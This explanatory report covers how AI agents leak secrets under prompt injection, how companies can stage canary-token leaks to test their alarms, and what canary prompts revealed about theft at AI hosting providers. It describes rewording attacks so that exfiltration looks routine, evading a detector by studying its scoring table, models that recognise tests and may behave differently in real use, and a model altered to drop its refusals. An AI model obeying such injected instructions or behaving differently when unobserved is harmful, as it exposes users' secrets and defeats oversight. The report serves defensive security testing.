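Some agents reveal secrets without being attacked, so a leak during an attack does not prove that the attack caused it. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) therefore runs each task twice, once with a clean web page and once with a poisoned one. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent leaks the secret in the poisoned run but not in the clean one.

The secret was a made-up token that unlocked nothing, and the tools only recorded what the agent asked them to do, so no data left the machine. Rahman and Kim first tried ten kinds of openly worded attack. They then reworded one attack in several ways to make the same leak look like a routine part of the task. They tested each attack with 10 or 20 pairs of runs, depending on the model.

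| Model | Openly worded attacks that succeeded | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The effect of wording is more likely to last. A company that tested GPT-4o with the openly worded attacks would have seen no leaks in 200 trials and might have stopped testing.

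Wording mattered even within a single kind of attack. Five paraphrases of one reworded attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%, and an attacker who tried three of them would have had a 96% chance that at least one worked. Rewording does not always help, since 13 new attacks that Rahman and Kim wrote with different pretexts failed in all 130 trials. Results also varied by chance. The same set of reworded attacks on GPT-4o produced 64 leaks out of 160 in one run and 51 in another, so a difference of that size between two versions of a company's defences is weak evidence that one is better.

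Clean runs can also measure false alarms, but the result depends on the secret. A random string that nobody uses will almost never appear in harmless text, so a scanner looking for it will have a false alarm rate near zero, as Rahman and Kim point out. A harder test would use a secret made of ordinary words, or one that the agent is allowed to send to one recipient but not another. For the fake supplier's bank account number, the clean runs should include harmless jobs that send the fake record, such as emailing an auditor the full supplier list.

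The software around a model also affects the result. Rahman and Kim tried four attacks on the ChatGPT product, three of which had worked on GPT-4o through the API, but the attacks failed in all 48 trials. They could not tell whether the product used a different model, an extra filter or stricter instructions. A company therefore needs to test the product it uses.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models are much harder to compromise, although results differ widely between developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final answer, which is close to a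 silent compromise.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a separate test of browser agents, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios when two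 additional safeguards were on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts to compromise it in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With safeguards, attackers still had a 57.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

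*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. It tested 19 models on 40 tasks in a working command-line environment, both normally and with hidden instructions from a set of 56 attacks. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 26.3% for GPT-5. Only 11 of the 56 attacks involved stealing data, so these are not rates of data theft. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, so users would usually have had no failed task to make them suspicious.

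Nguyen and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends heavily on how runs are scored. The 12.6% for GPT-5.4 comes from another language model that read a record of each run. Software that checked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password, put the rate at 19.6%. People who reviewed a sample of the runs found that the language model tended to miss compromises. A company testing its own alarms should therefore check what arrived at the destination to decide whether data escaped.

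They then repeated 456 successful attacks against the same models inside two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Some of this drop may be chance, because the sample included only attacks that had already succeeded once, and a model can respond differently the next time. Even so, a company can't assume that a rate measured in one agent applies to another.

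These newer figures all measure how often agents obey an attack, not how often an alarm catches it. Testing the alarms by attacking the agent gets harder as the agent becomes more resistant. If one attempt in 500 succeeds, as in the benchmark result for Opus 5, a company would need about 30,000 attempts to produce 60 compromises.

### Staging a leak

The invented company can avoid this problem by causing some of the leaks itself. A tester gives the dispatcher a tool call that contains a canary token, as if the model had written it. This checks the scanner, logs and alerts without needing the model to misbehave. The company should also send the agent some real injections, because a model may alter or split a token in ways the tester would not think of.

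Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, the documentation for a security testing product, describes a safe way to run such tests. The software creates a unique token that grants no access, and a server called a collector records whether the token reaches it. A tester who has only the agent's web address and an access key can put the token into the conversation, without planting anything in the customer's systems. To test whether the agent would leak from its real data store, the customer plants the token there and gives the tester only its hash, which lets the tester recognise the token if it leaks. The software does not close a test while any token is still active, and it removes tokens left behind by a test that crashed.

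The collector records the tokens it receives independently of the alarm. If a token arrives and no alarm sounds, the alarm has missed it. If no token arrives, the scanner may have blocked it, or the test may have failed. The tester can find out which by repeating the run in an isolated copy of the system with blocking turned off.

Each route out of the company needs its own test:

| Route | What the tester does | What should happen |
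|---|---|---|
| Email | Sends a fake supplier's account number to an outside test inbox, in the body, then the subject, then an attachment | The scanner blocks each message and raises an alarm |
| Web request | Requests a collector address that contains a token | The scanner blocks the request and raises an alarm |
| Image in an answer | Displays an answer with an image on the collector's server | The client refuses to load the image and reports it |
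| Upload | Uploads a decoy record to a test account on an approved service | The alarm identifies the unfamiliar account |
| DNS lookup | Looks up a name that contains a token, under a test domain | The DNS resolver's log triggers an alarm |
| Code the agent runs | Runs a program that contacts the collector directly | The proxy reports a request with no matching tool call |

The tester should also try the decoy AWS key from outside the company's network and check that the alert arrives within 30 minutes.

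A test should end only when a person has responded. An alert sent to the mailbox of someone who has left the company is a miss, even if all the software worked. The staff on duty should not know about the test in advance, and at least one test should take place at night or on a holiday. The staff pass if they can identify the token, its location and the session that leaked it. One manager should know about the test and be ready to stop them before they cancel real keys or suspend the production agent. The company should record how long each step took, since a leak discovered on Monday morning may have continued all weekend.

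Dreadnode's tokens begin with "DN-CANARY", which makes them easy to find and delete afterwards, but the label could also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to say that they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. An agent might ignore an obviously staged email but obey one from a real attacker. For injection tests, the company should use tokens and emails that look like its ordinary data and mail. Labelled tokens are fine for tool calls that the tester writes, because no model is involved.

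### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company stages 60 leaks and its alarms catch all of them. If the alarms actually miss a share m of such leaks, the probability of catching n in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A perfect score would be unlikely if the true miss rate were 5% or more, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. For larger tests with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit as the exact calculation.

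| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The same calculation works for any result of zero. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. For the 48 failed attacks on ChatGPT, the limit is about 6%, or 7.4% by Rahman and Kim's slightly more conservative method. Chauhan and Revankar's scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

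One miss in 60 trials raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%, and the company would need 93 trials with no more than one miss to bring it down to 5%. It should also investigate the miss, since the cause may be fixable.

The trials need to cover each route separately. If the company spreads 60 trials evenly over the six routes in the table, each route gets only ten, and its miss rate could be as high as 26%. Testing every route 60 times takes 360 trials, which is practical when software sends the tool calls and checks the alarms, and a person doesn't need to answer every alert. One trial per route is enough to reveal a complete failure, such as a route that nobody records. The company could therefore run one trial per route after every software update and the full set perhaps twice a year.

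The arithmetic applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. Sending the same email 60 times shows how reliably the alarms catch that email, but gives little evidence about other emails. Detection can fall sharply on new material. Munirathinam tested a prompt-shield detector that looks for changes in writing style that suggest a second author. On the project's own artificial documents, adding this detector to prompt-shield's older rules raised detection of hidden instructions from 80% to 100%, with no false alarms. Munirathinam then tried the style detector alone on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained reworded attacks, and it caught none of the attacks. Together with other detectors it caught 22 of the 30, and the published scores imply two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents. The company should ask someone who has not seen its alarm rules to write some of the attacks, and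 hold back a few until the rules are final.

Real attackers also choose their attacks. If the alarms miss 5% of attacks at random, an attacker who keeps trying new ones against the company will set off 19 alarms on average before one gets through. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the same scanner avoids those alarms. Munirathinam tested this with a detector that compares text with known attack phrases. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, and none of the 20 after the attacker took account of its public scoring table.

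## Using canary tokens to check model suppliers

Alarms inside a company may never detect a theft at one of its suppliers. At each step, the invented company's agent software sends the whole context, including strangers' emails and suppliers' bank details, to whoever runs the model. That may be the model's developer or a hosting company that runs other developers' models on its own machines. The request may also pass through a router, a service that offers many models through one account and forwards each request to a hosting company.

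The encrypted connection ends at the router, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, so the router can read the full request, copy secrets from it, and rewrite the model's tool calls. According to Coin Insider, *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found that nine inserted malicious code and 17 touched the researchers' decoy AWS keys. The paid routers came from online shops and the free ones from public communities, so the rates may be much lower for established services.

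### Two million prompts with decoys

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a much larger test that included widely used services. Between July and November 2026, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, where HD Moore is chief research officer, sent about two million prompts containing unique web addresses, DNS names, links to private code repositories and decoy credentials.

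Each secret went into only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. When somebody used a secret, Dragos could look up the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) adds that the AWS keys were real but belonged to empty accounts with full logging.

Dragos also mapped the routes its prompts took. It included in them the address of an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the request. It also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, so the final error exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

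Dragos wrote all the prompts, so no outsider could hide instructions in them. The leaks it found came from suppliers, not prompt injection. These findings show that canary tokens can expose thefts nobody had noticed, but they don't show how often attackers hijack agents.

### Theft at three hosting companies

The most serious finding was that attackers had stolen data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, an attacker obtained about 200 AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October.

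The attacker tested some keys within hours. They then listed the accounts' file stores, searched the AWS services that hold passwords and settings, and tried to switch on AI models at the owner's expense. They also tried to create new users, which would have let them keep their access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. In total, the stolen keys generated tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

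One attacker seems to have breached two of the companies, because someone used secrets from both almost immediately from a single rented server. On November 1 this attacker also began using ARTEX, an AI-driven attack program, but only to check that the keys still worked. ARTEX identified itself by name in some of Amazon's logs. KBY Technologies notes that such labels appeared in only a small fraction of the traffic, so a victim who searched for them would have missed most of the traffic.

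A used key proves that someone obtained the text of one particular request, but not where they copied it, because the request passed through several machines. Dragos infers that the copying happened at the provider's point of entry, since some stolen keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies points out that this interpretation is unconfirmed. A router in front of the provider would also have had the rejected requests, and an error log might have too.

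Dragos also reports that the attackers stole every request it sent during the late-October periods. Dragos presumably identified those periods from the stolen keys, so the 100% is the rate of loss while the attack was running, not the provider's usual rate. Still, attackers who took every decoy were probably taking all the other requests too, and Dragos considers it almost certain that they copied real customers' prompts.

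The count of three is a minimum, because a thief who copied prompts but never tried the keys would have gone undetected. It also can't be converted into an industry-wide rate without knowing how many hosting companies were tested. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations.

### Resellers who read the prompts

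In the second finding, sellers on an open marketplace for AI models collected prompts without a break-in. They offered the lowest prices and turned on request logging. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords* explains that they needed only the marketplace's standard logging features.

Moore identified the leaking routes by sending otherwise identical requests, each containing different secrets, to the same model through different resellers and watching which secrets people used. Some appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to Dragos's decoy servers as the administrator, typing each attempt by hand. The same computer then tested several of the planted AWS keys.

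Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. A customer who deliberately avoided the marketplace could therefore still have had prompts read there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped the forwarding.

### Links opened despite a promise not to store prompts

Many suppliers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or responses after answering a request. OpenRouter, a large router, defines it as no routine storage after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. Customers can require it for all their requests or for individual ones.

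Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab had opened the planted links in over half of the prompts that its models received from July to October. The share was about two-thirds among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so these settings gave no visible protection. The higher share might only reflect a different mix of models and routes.

The same scraper also fetched links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosting companies offering the lab's models. Later, a program on another cloud service tried to copy the private code repositories named in the prompts, but only those named in prompts to that lab's models.

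The timing of a fetch affects what it proves. A system could open a link while answering the prompt and then delete everything, which would be consistent with a promise not to store data. Even then, if the system belongs to a company the customer never chose, the fetch shows that the prompt, or at least the link, travelled further than the customer expected.

A late visit is much better evidence of storage. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had another source for the rest. Dragos concludes that this person was reading a stored copy of the prompt. The link could also have come from a scraper's log without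 the surrounding text, but part of the prompt would still have been stored.

In another case, a large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to the provider's search service. A web crawler may simply have added the address to its list.

Dragos does not name the Chinese lab. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a short Czech summary of Ars Technica's report, identifies it as MiniMax and lists Atlas Cloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter as the intermediaries through which the data arrived.

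### How OpenRouter and its suppliers responded

On November 22, three days after Moore's post, OpenRouter publicly removed three providers and notified every customer who might have been affected. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider. OpenRouter said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems.

According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, some of the 125 endpoints lost their status only as a precaution and can regain it by passing validation. OpenRouter is also permanently adopting Dragos's method to check whether providers forward or leak requests. Its documentation had described retention policies "as reflected in each provider's terms", so the old labels were based on what providers had promised. A label that depends on passing a test is better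 evidence. In this case, canary tokens led a major intermediary to change its rules.

Reports disagree about which companies OpenRouter removed. KBY Technologies, writing early on November 22, and Network Security Magazine report that OpenRouter did not name them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name Together AI, Phala and Novita. Both rely on a November 23 BleepingComputer article, and ENTER.CO also cites OpenRouter's announcement. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, gives a different list, qualifies it with "apparently" and cites a social media post.

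| Company | What it disclosed | Dates | Status on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Someone downloaded samples of stored prompts | Prompts from June and July | Removed, according to ENTER.CO and IT之家 |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests | October 21 to 22, possibly until November 8 | Removed, according to ENTER.CO, IT之家 and Miller |
| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | May 28 to November 11 | Removed, according to ENTER.CO and IT之家 |
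| Atlas Cloud | An incident involving a third party | Not reported | Withdrew voluntarily, according to ENTER.CO; removed, according to Miller |
| GMI Cloud | Nothing reported | Not reported | Removed, according to Miller |

Phala is the only company on both lists, and Miller adds that Phala's traffic from OpenRouter stopped after November 11. For the other two companies, the list based on BleepingComputer seems more reliable because it draws on named reporting and OpenRouter's announcement.

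Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has confirmed that the three removed companies are the three that had intruders. If Novita was among those removed, the two groups probably differ, because Novita disclosed a routing error but no intruder. That error would better fit the finding about the Chinese lab. Phala's breach overlapped in time with the thefts Dragos saw in late October, but that alone doesn't show they were the same incident.

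A promise to delete every prompt after answering it, even if kept, would have prevented only the theft at Together AI, which had stored prompts and was breached with a credential that an AI coding agent had exposed on GitHub. Deletion would not have stopped Novita from passing requests on to another company. Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Nor would deletion have stopped Phala's attacker, who compromised a server while it was handling live requests.

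### A test that a buyer can repeat

Moore recommends that customers plant their own canary tokens and see where they go. A company only has to check the few routes it uses, so it doesn't need two million prompts.

Suppose the invented company buys its model from hosting company A through a router. It could write 1,000 prompts that resemble its agent's normal work but contain only made-up data. Each should have its own AWS key and web address, and the company should use each pair in a single request. It would then send 200 prompts along each of five routes:

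- to the model's developer directly
- to A directly
- to A through the router, without zero data retention
- to A through the router, with zero data retention
- to a second hosting company, B, through the same router, without zero data retention

The prompts should use the same wording on every route, so that only the tokens differ. The company has to choose the hosting provider for each request and turn off automatic switching between providers, or it will not know which route it tested. It should also turn off web search and similar tools, because a model that can open links might fetch the token's address while answering. For every token, the registry should record the time, model, router, provider, privacy setting and any error message.

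Another 50 tokens should go into the registry but not into any prompt. If one of these fires, the leak is probably in the company's own systems.

**When to send the prompts.** The largest theft Dragos found took place during a few short periods, so a company that sends all its prompts in one afternoon could easily miss such an attack. Suppose an attacker copies everything that reaches A for two hours a week, or 1.2% of the time. A single batch would have a 1.2% chance of falling in those hours. If the company spreads 200 prompts randomly over several weeks, the chance that the attacker copies at least one is

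1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

If the attacker tests only half of the keys they copy, the chance of an alarm falls to about 70%.

The company could check the results after one day and again after 30, then leave the tokens active and monitored for at least 90 days. Dragos saw attackers test keys within hours, but the Feishu visit came after 24 days and the American provider's crawler was still active after two months. The company should record fetches that come within a few seconds separately from those that come a week later, since only the later ones are good evidence of storage.

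**How to read the result.** A single alarm shows that a leak happened somewhere on a route. Comparing the routes narrows down the source.

| Where tokens fire | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| On A's routes, both directly and through the router | A, or another company to which A forwards requests |
| On A's and B's routes through the router, but not on A's direct route | The router |
| On A's routes through the router only | The router may be sending A's traffic elsewhere |
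| On every route | The company's own systems, or leaks at several suppliers |
| Equally often with and without zero data retention | The same source as before, and the setting does not stop it |

These are only the most likely explanations, particularly if few tokens fire. With 200 prompts per setting and about half of the tokens firing, a difference of less than ten percentage points between settings could easily be due to chance. The company should retest any suspicious route with new tokens before accusing a supplier.

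If no tokens fire on a route, the company can be 95% confident that less than about 1.5% of such prompts would have triggered an alarm during the test. The real rate of copying could be much higher, because some thieves never try the keys. A clean result also goes out of date when a supplier changes its routing or an intruder breaks in. After the first round, the company could keep sending ten prompts a day along the routes it uses, a small addition to its 20,000 daily sessions.

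**What to tell the supplier.** To investigate, a supplier needs the time of the request, the model and the account, but not the whole token. Dragos revealed only eight characters of a link, so the provider's staff could not have opened the link by copying it from Dragos's report, which made the later visit from China informative. Meanwhile, the company should move its sensitive work to another route and replace any real credentials that have appeared in its prompts since the earliest leak.

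A supplier could treat a test account differently from one in regular use, so the company should also plant some tokens in its agent's real work. An alarm from one of these could mean either prompt injection or a leak at a supplier, and the dispatcher's log helps distinguish the two. If the agent sent the token out through a tool call, someone may have hijacked the agent. If the log and the proxy show that the token left only in requests to the model, the supplier or router is the most likely source of the leak.

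### Stronger promises and what tokens miss

Buying directly from a large developer removes the intermediaries, but the prompts may still be stored. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a system that would look for misuse without giving up zero data retention. A buyer should therefore check the terms for the particular model as well as the company.

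A more technical approach is private inference, in which the model runs inside protected hardware. The hardware hides the data from the machine's operator and signs a certificate showing which code is running. The customer's software can check the certificate before it sends a prompt.

The protection works only if the supplier uses it properly. Miller reports that Phala sells only private inference, yet the server attackers breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The code inside the protected hardware can also have flaws. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) describes an attacker who exploited such a flaw in November at NEAR AI, another private inference supplier. The attacker could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them.

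Outside reviewers had come close to finding that weakness. According to Miller, they warned in August that some of NEAR AI's control functions required no password, but missed the two further flaws the attacker used. Certificates and canary tokens are therefore useful together. A certificate identifies the code before the customer sends anything, and a canary token can reveal a leak that its reviewers did not foresee.

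Neither the decoys nor a promise about storage would help a buyer detect a supplier that answers with the wrong model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who replaced a hosted model with a copy altered to remove most of its refusals. Prime Intellect found no evidence that prompts had left its systems, so a canary token would not have triggered an alert. Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the swap too, because the altered copy did just as well on tests of ability. On one set of 100 harmful requests, however, refusals fell from 98 to 1. A buyer could catch a change like this by sending the same few prompts every day, including some that the model normally refuses, and comparing the answers.

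## Deciding what protection is worth paying for

OpenRouter dropped suppliers because it had evidence of leaks, but most companies choose protection for their agents without it. They don't know how often thieves succeed or how many thefts a product would stop. Economic research suggests that this ignorance lowers both the quality of security products and the amount companies spend on them. If so, alarms and records that reveal losses might raise spending.

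### Why unseen losses can lower spending

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how ill-informed buyers can drive good products out of a market. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, applied the argument to security products. His example has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers offer $2,000, the average value. Nobody sells a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are on sale, the price falls to $1,000.

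Protection for agents could go the same way. If two products both claim to stop 95% of injections, a customer who never sees the injections that succeed can't tell which claim is true. The better product probably costs more to make, and its vendor has no easy way to justify the higher price.

Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson describes how it can fail too. Under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, the vendor pays the laboratory and can shop around for the most lenient one. An older American scheme, the Orange Book, avoided this problem because the government relied on the products and evaluated them itself. The invented company can also do its own evaluation by running the same staged leaks through two products before buying either. It may still buy the worse one, because managers often choose big-name suppliers to avoid blame, as Anderson notes.

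Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the sellers in Akerlof's model know what they are selling, whereas security vendors may be as ignorant as their customers. This seems plausible for injection detectors such as Munirathinam's, which did well in the project's own tests but failed on new attacks. Staged leaks would still help, because the vendor would learn from the result too.

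Even a buyer who knows exactly what a product does still has to estimate the losses it would prevent. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, provide the standard model. Let v be the chance of a breach with no extra protection and L the potential loss, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars reduces the chance of a breach to S(z, v). The company should choose z to maximise

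(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The net benefit of protection is the loss avoided minus the money spent. The company should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. For the types of protection that Gordon and Loeb considered, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Later work showed that relaxing one of their conditions can raise that limit to 100%.

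In the model, a low estimate of expected loss can lead a company to spend nothing on protection. Suppose z dollars of protection reduces the invented company's expected yearly loss from E to E/(1 + z/40,000), so the first $40,000 halves it. If the company expects to lose $400,000 a year, it should spend about $86,500. If it expects to lose $20,000, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent only 50 cents of loss. A company that has never seen a theft could easily believe the lower figure, even if it is wrong.

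### How a year of alarms changes the estimate

Suppose each compromise costs the invented company $400,000 and a product would prevent 60% of them. If the company averages one compromise a year, the product would save it an average of $240,000 a year, so it should pay no more than that annually.

The company does not know the true average, but it can express its uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the possible averages. The curve has two settings, shape and rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. With both set to 1, the mean is one compromise a year, and there is a 63% chance that the true average is below one and a 5% chance that it is above three.

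If compromises occur independently, the company can update this curve by simple addition. It adds the number of compromises its alarms have revealed to the shape. It adds the detection rate multiplied by the years of monitoring to the rate, because a year with alarms that catch half of compromises is as informative as half a year with perfect ones. The new mean is therefore

(1 + compromises found) / (1 + detection rate × years)

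The table shows the results after one year.

| Compromises found | Mean, if alarms catch 50% | Product worth up to | Mean, if alarms catch 5% | Product worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 a year | $160,000 | 0.95 a year | $229,000 |
| One | 1.33 a year | $320,000 | 1.90 a year | $457,000 |
| Two | 2.00 a year | $480,000 | 2.86 a year | $686,000 |

A year without an alert from the better alarms cuts the product's estimated value by a third. The worse alarms miss 95% of compromises, so the absence of alerts is very weak evidence of safety, and it would take ten years without one to lower the estimate by as much.

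A quiet year is also the most likely result. Under the company's starting beliefs, alarms that catch half of compromises have a two in three chance of finding none in a year. In the other third of cases, the estimate rises by more on average than it falls after a quiet year, so the average of the possible new estimates is still one compromise a year. A company with unbiased beliefs therefore can't expect monitoring to increase its budget on average. Monitoring tends to raise spending only at companies that had underestimated their losses, and to lower it at those that had overestimated them.

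The calculation counts only compromises that staff have confirmed. The company expects two accidental token alarms a year, so an uninvestigated alarm is weak evidence of a compromise. If the company gets one alarm all year and never learns the cause, the mean falls to 0.76 and the product is worth about $183,000. The estimate falls because one alarm is fewer than the 2.5 the company expected.

The company also has to know its detection rate. If it believes its alarms catch half of compromises when they catch only 5%, a year without alarms will lead it to value the product at $160,000 instead of $229,000. It can prevent this mistake by staging leaks to measure the rate.

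The example also shows how to value the monitoring itself. Suppose the product costs $200,000 a year. Without monitoring, the company would buy the product and expect to gain $40,000. With alarms that catch half of compromises, a quiet year would lower the product's value to $160,000, so the company would skip it and save $40,000. Since two years in three are quiet, the information is worth about $26,700 for the next year's decision. Alarms that catch 5% are worth nothing for this decision, because the company would buy the product whether or not they found anything. Either kind of alarm might still pay for itself by letting staff stop a theft early.

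### What disclosure laws changed

Laws that force companies to announce breaches offer a historical test of whether visible losses raise spending. California passed the first such American law in September 2002, and every other state followed. Shortly before it passed, an intruder had broken into a California data centre that held information about state senators and other state officials, and the centre's managers had kept the breach quiet for two months.

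*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) explains the theory behind these laws. Customers would stop buying from a company that had lost their data, so companies would invest in security to avoid losing revenue.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, measured one part of that investment using the Internet Archive's copies of old websites, which often record the version of web server software each site was running. He collected these records for 213,810 American companies. To isolate the effect of California's law, he compared restaurants, shops, clinics and similar businesses inside and outside the state. Their customers are mostly local, so a business elsewhere had little reason to worry about California's rules.

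After the law, Californian companies using Apache server software ran versions that were 0.33 to 0.49 months newer than they otherwise would have been, an improvement of 1.7% to 2.7%. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by about 7%. There was no clear effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but the records for that software showed only major versions.

These changes are small and probably prevented few breaches. In a separate analysis, Murciano-Goroff found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicised hack. The odds were 18.5% higher for software about 2.7 times as old. He describes this as the increase for each extra month of age, but his calculation uses the logarithm of age. By that estimate, software 1.7% newer would be associated with odds only about 0.3% lower.

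A more specific warning had a much clearer effect. In July 2002, news of a security flaw in Apache led many companies inside and outside California to update at once. The change was so large that Murciano-Goroff started his analysis after it, to avoid confusing the response to the flaw with the effect of the law. Updating was free and fixed a known problem, so it was an easier decision than paying for protection against an uncertain problem.

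Other studies of disclosure laws reach different conclusions:

- Ashraf and Sunder, in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that companies became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment, and that risk to shareholders fell.
- *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports more investment among companies that faced stricter laws or a higher risk of a breach. Insiders at companies that did not invest more made larger profits from selling shares.
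- *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* reports no decrease in the number or size of breaches.
- A 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, which Murciano-Goroff summarises, found that hospitals encrypted more data in states that exempted lost encrypted data from disclosure.

The first two findings are consistent with the third if the extra investment was too small or too poorly chosen to prevent many breaches. Better detection could also have hidden an improvement by raising the number of breaches companies found. The hospitals' response suggests that companies may look for the cheapest way to avoid an announcement, which in this case also protected patients.

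The laws are an imperfect guide to what canary tokens would do. The laws work because companies fear publicity, whereas a token first alerts the company itself and may never lead to a public announcement.

### What companies do after their own breaches

The closest evidence on private knowledge comes from IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). IBM paid the Ponemon Institute to study 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. After their breach, 64% planned to spend more on security. Ponemon questioned 456 of them again in May 2026, and 85% planned to spend more after learning how capable the newest AI models were at cyberattacks.

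News about other people's technology therefore seems to have led more companies to plan extra spending than their own losses did. The comparison is rough, because the second group was smaller and may have included companies more interested in the subject. Both figures also measure plans rather than purchases, and IBM sells security software and consulting. Even so, about a third of companies with a confirmed breach did not plan to spend more.

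Some may have had sound reasons. A company that already expected an occasional breach would learn little from having one. Others may have been short of money. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that American companies held more cash after a breach and reduced their overall investment. Overall investment includes factories and equipment as well as security, so security spending could have risen while the total fell.

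Some evidence also suggests that companies don't learn much from incidents. Financial Cryptography cites a Forrester study, paid for by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective however many incidents it had seen. Unlike the company in the worked example, which changes its estimate after every confirmed compromise, these companies apparently did not revise their opinions in response to incidents.

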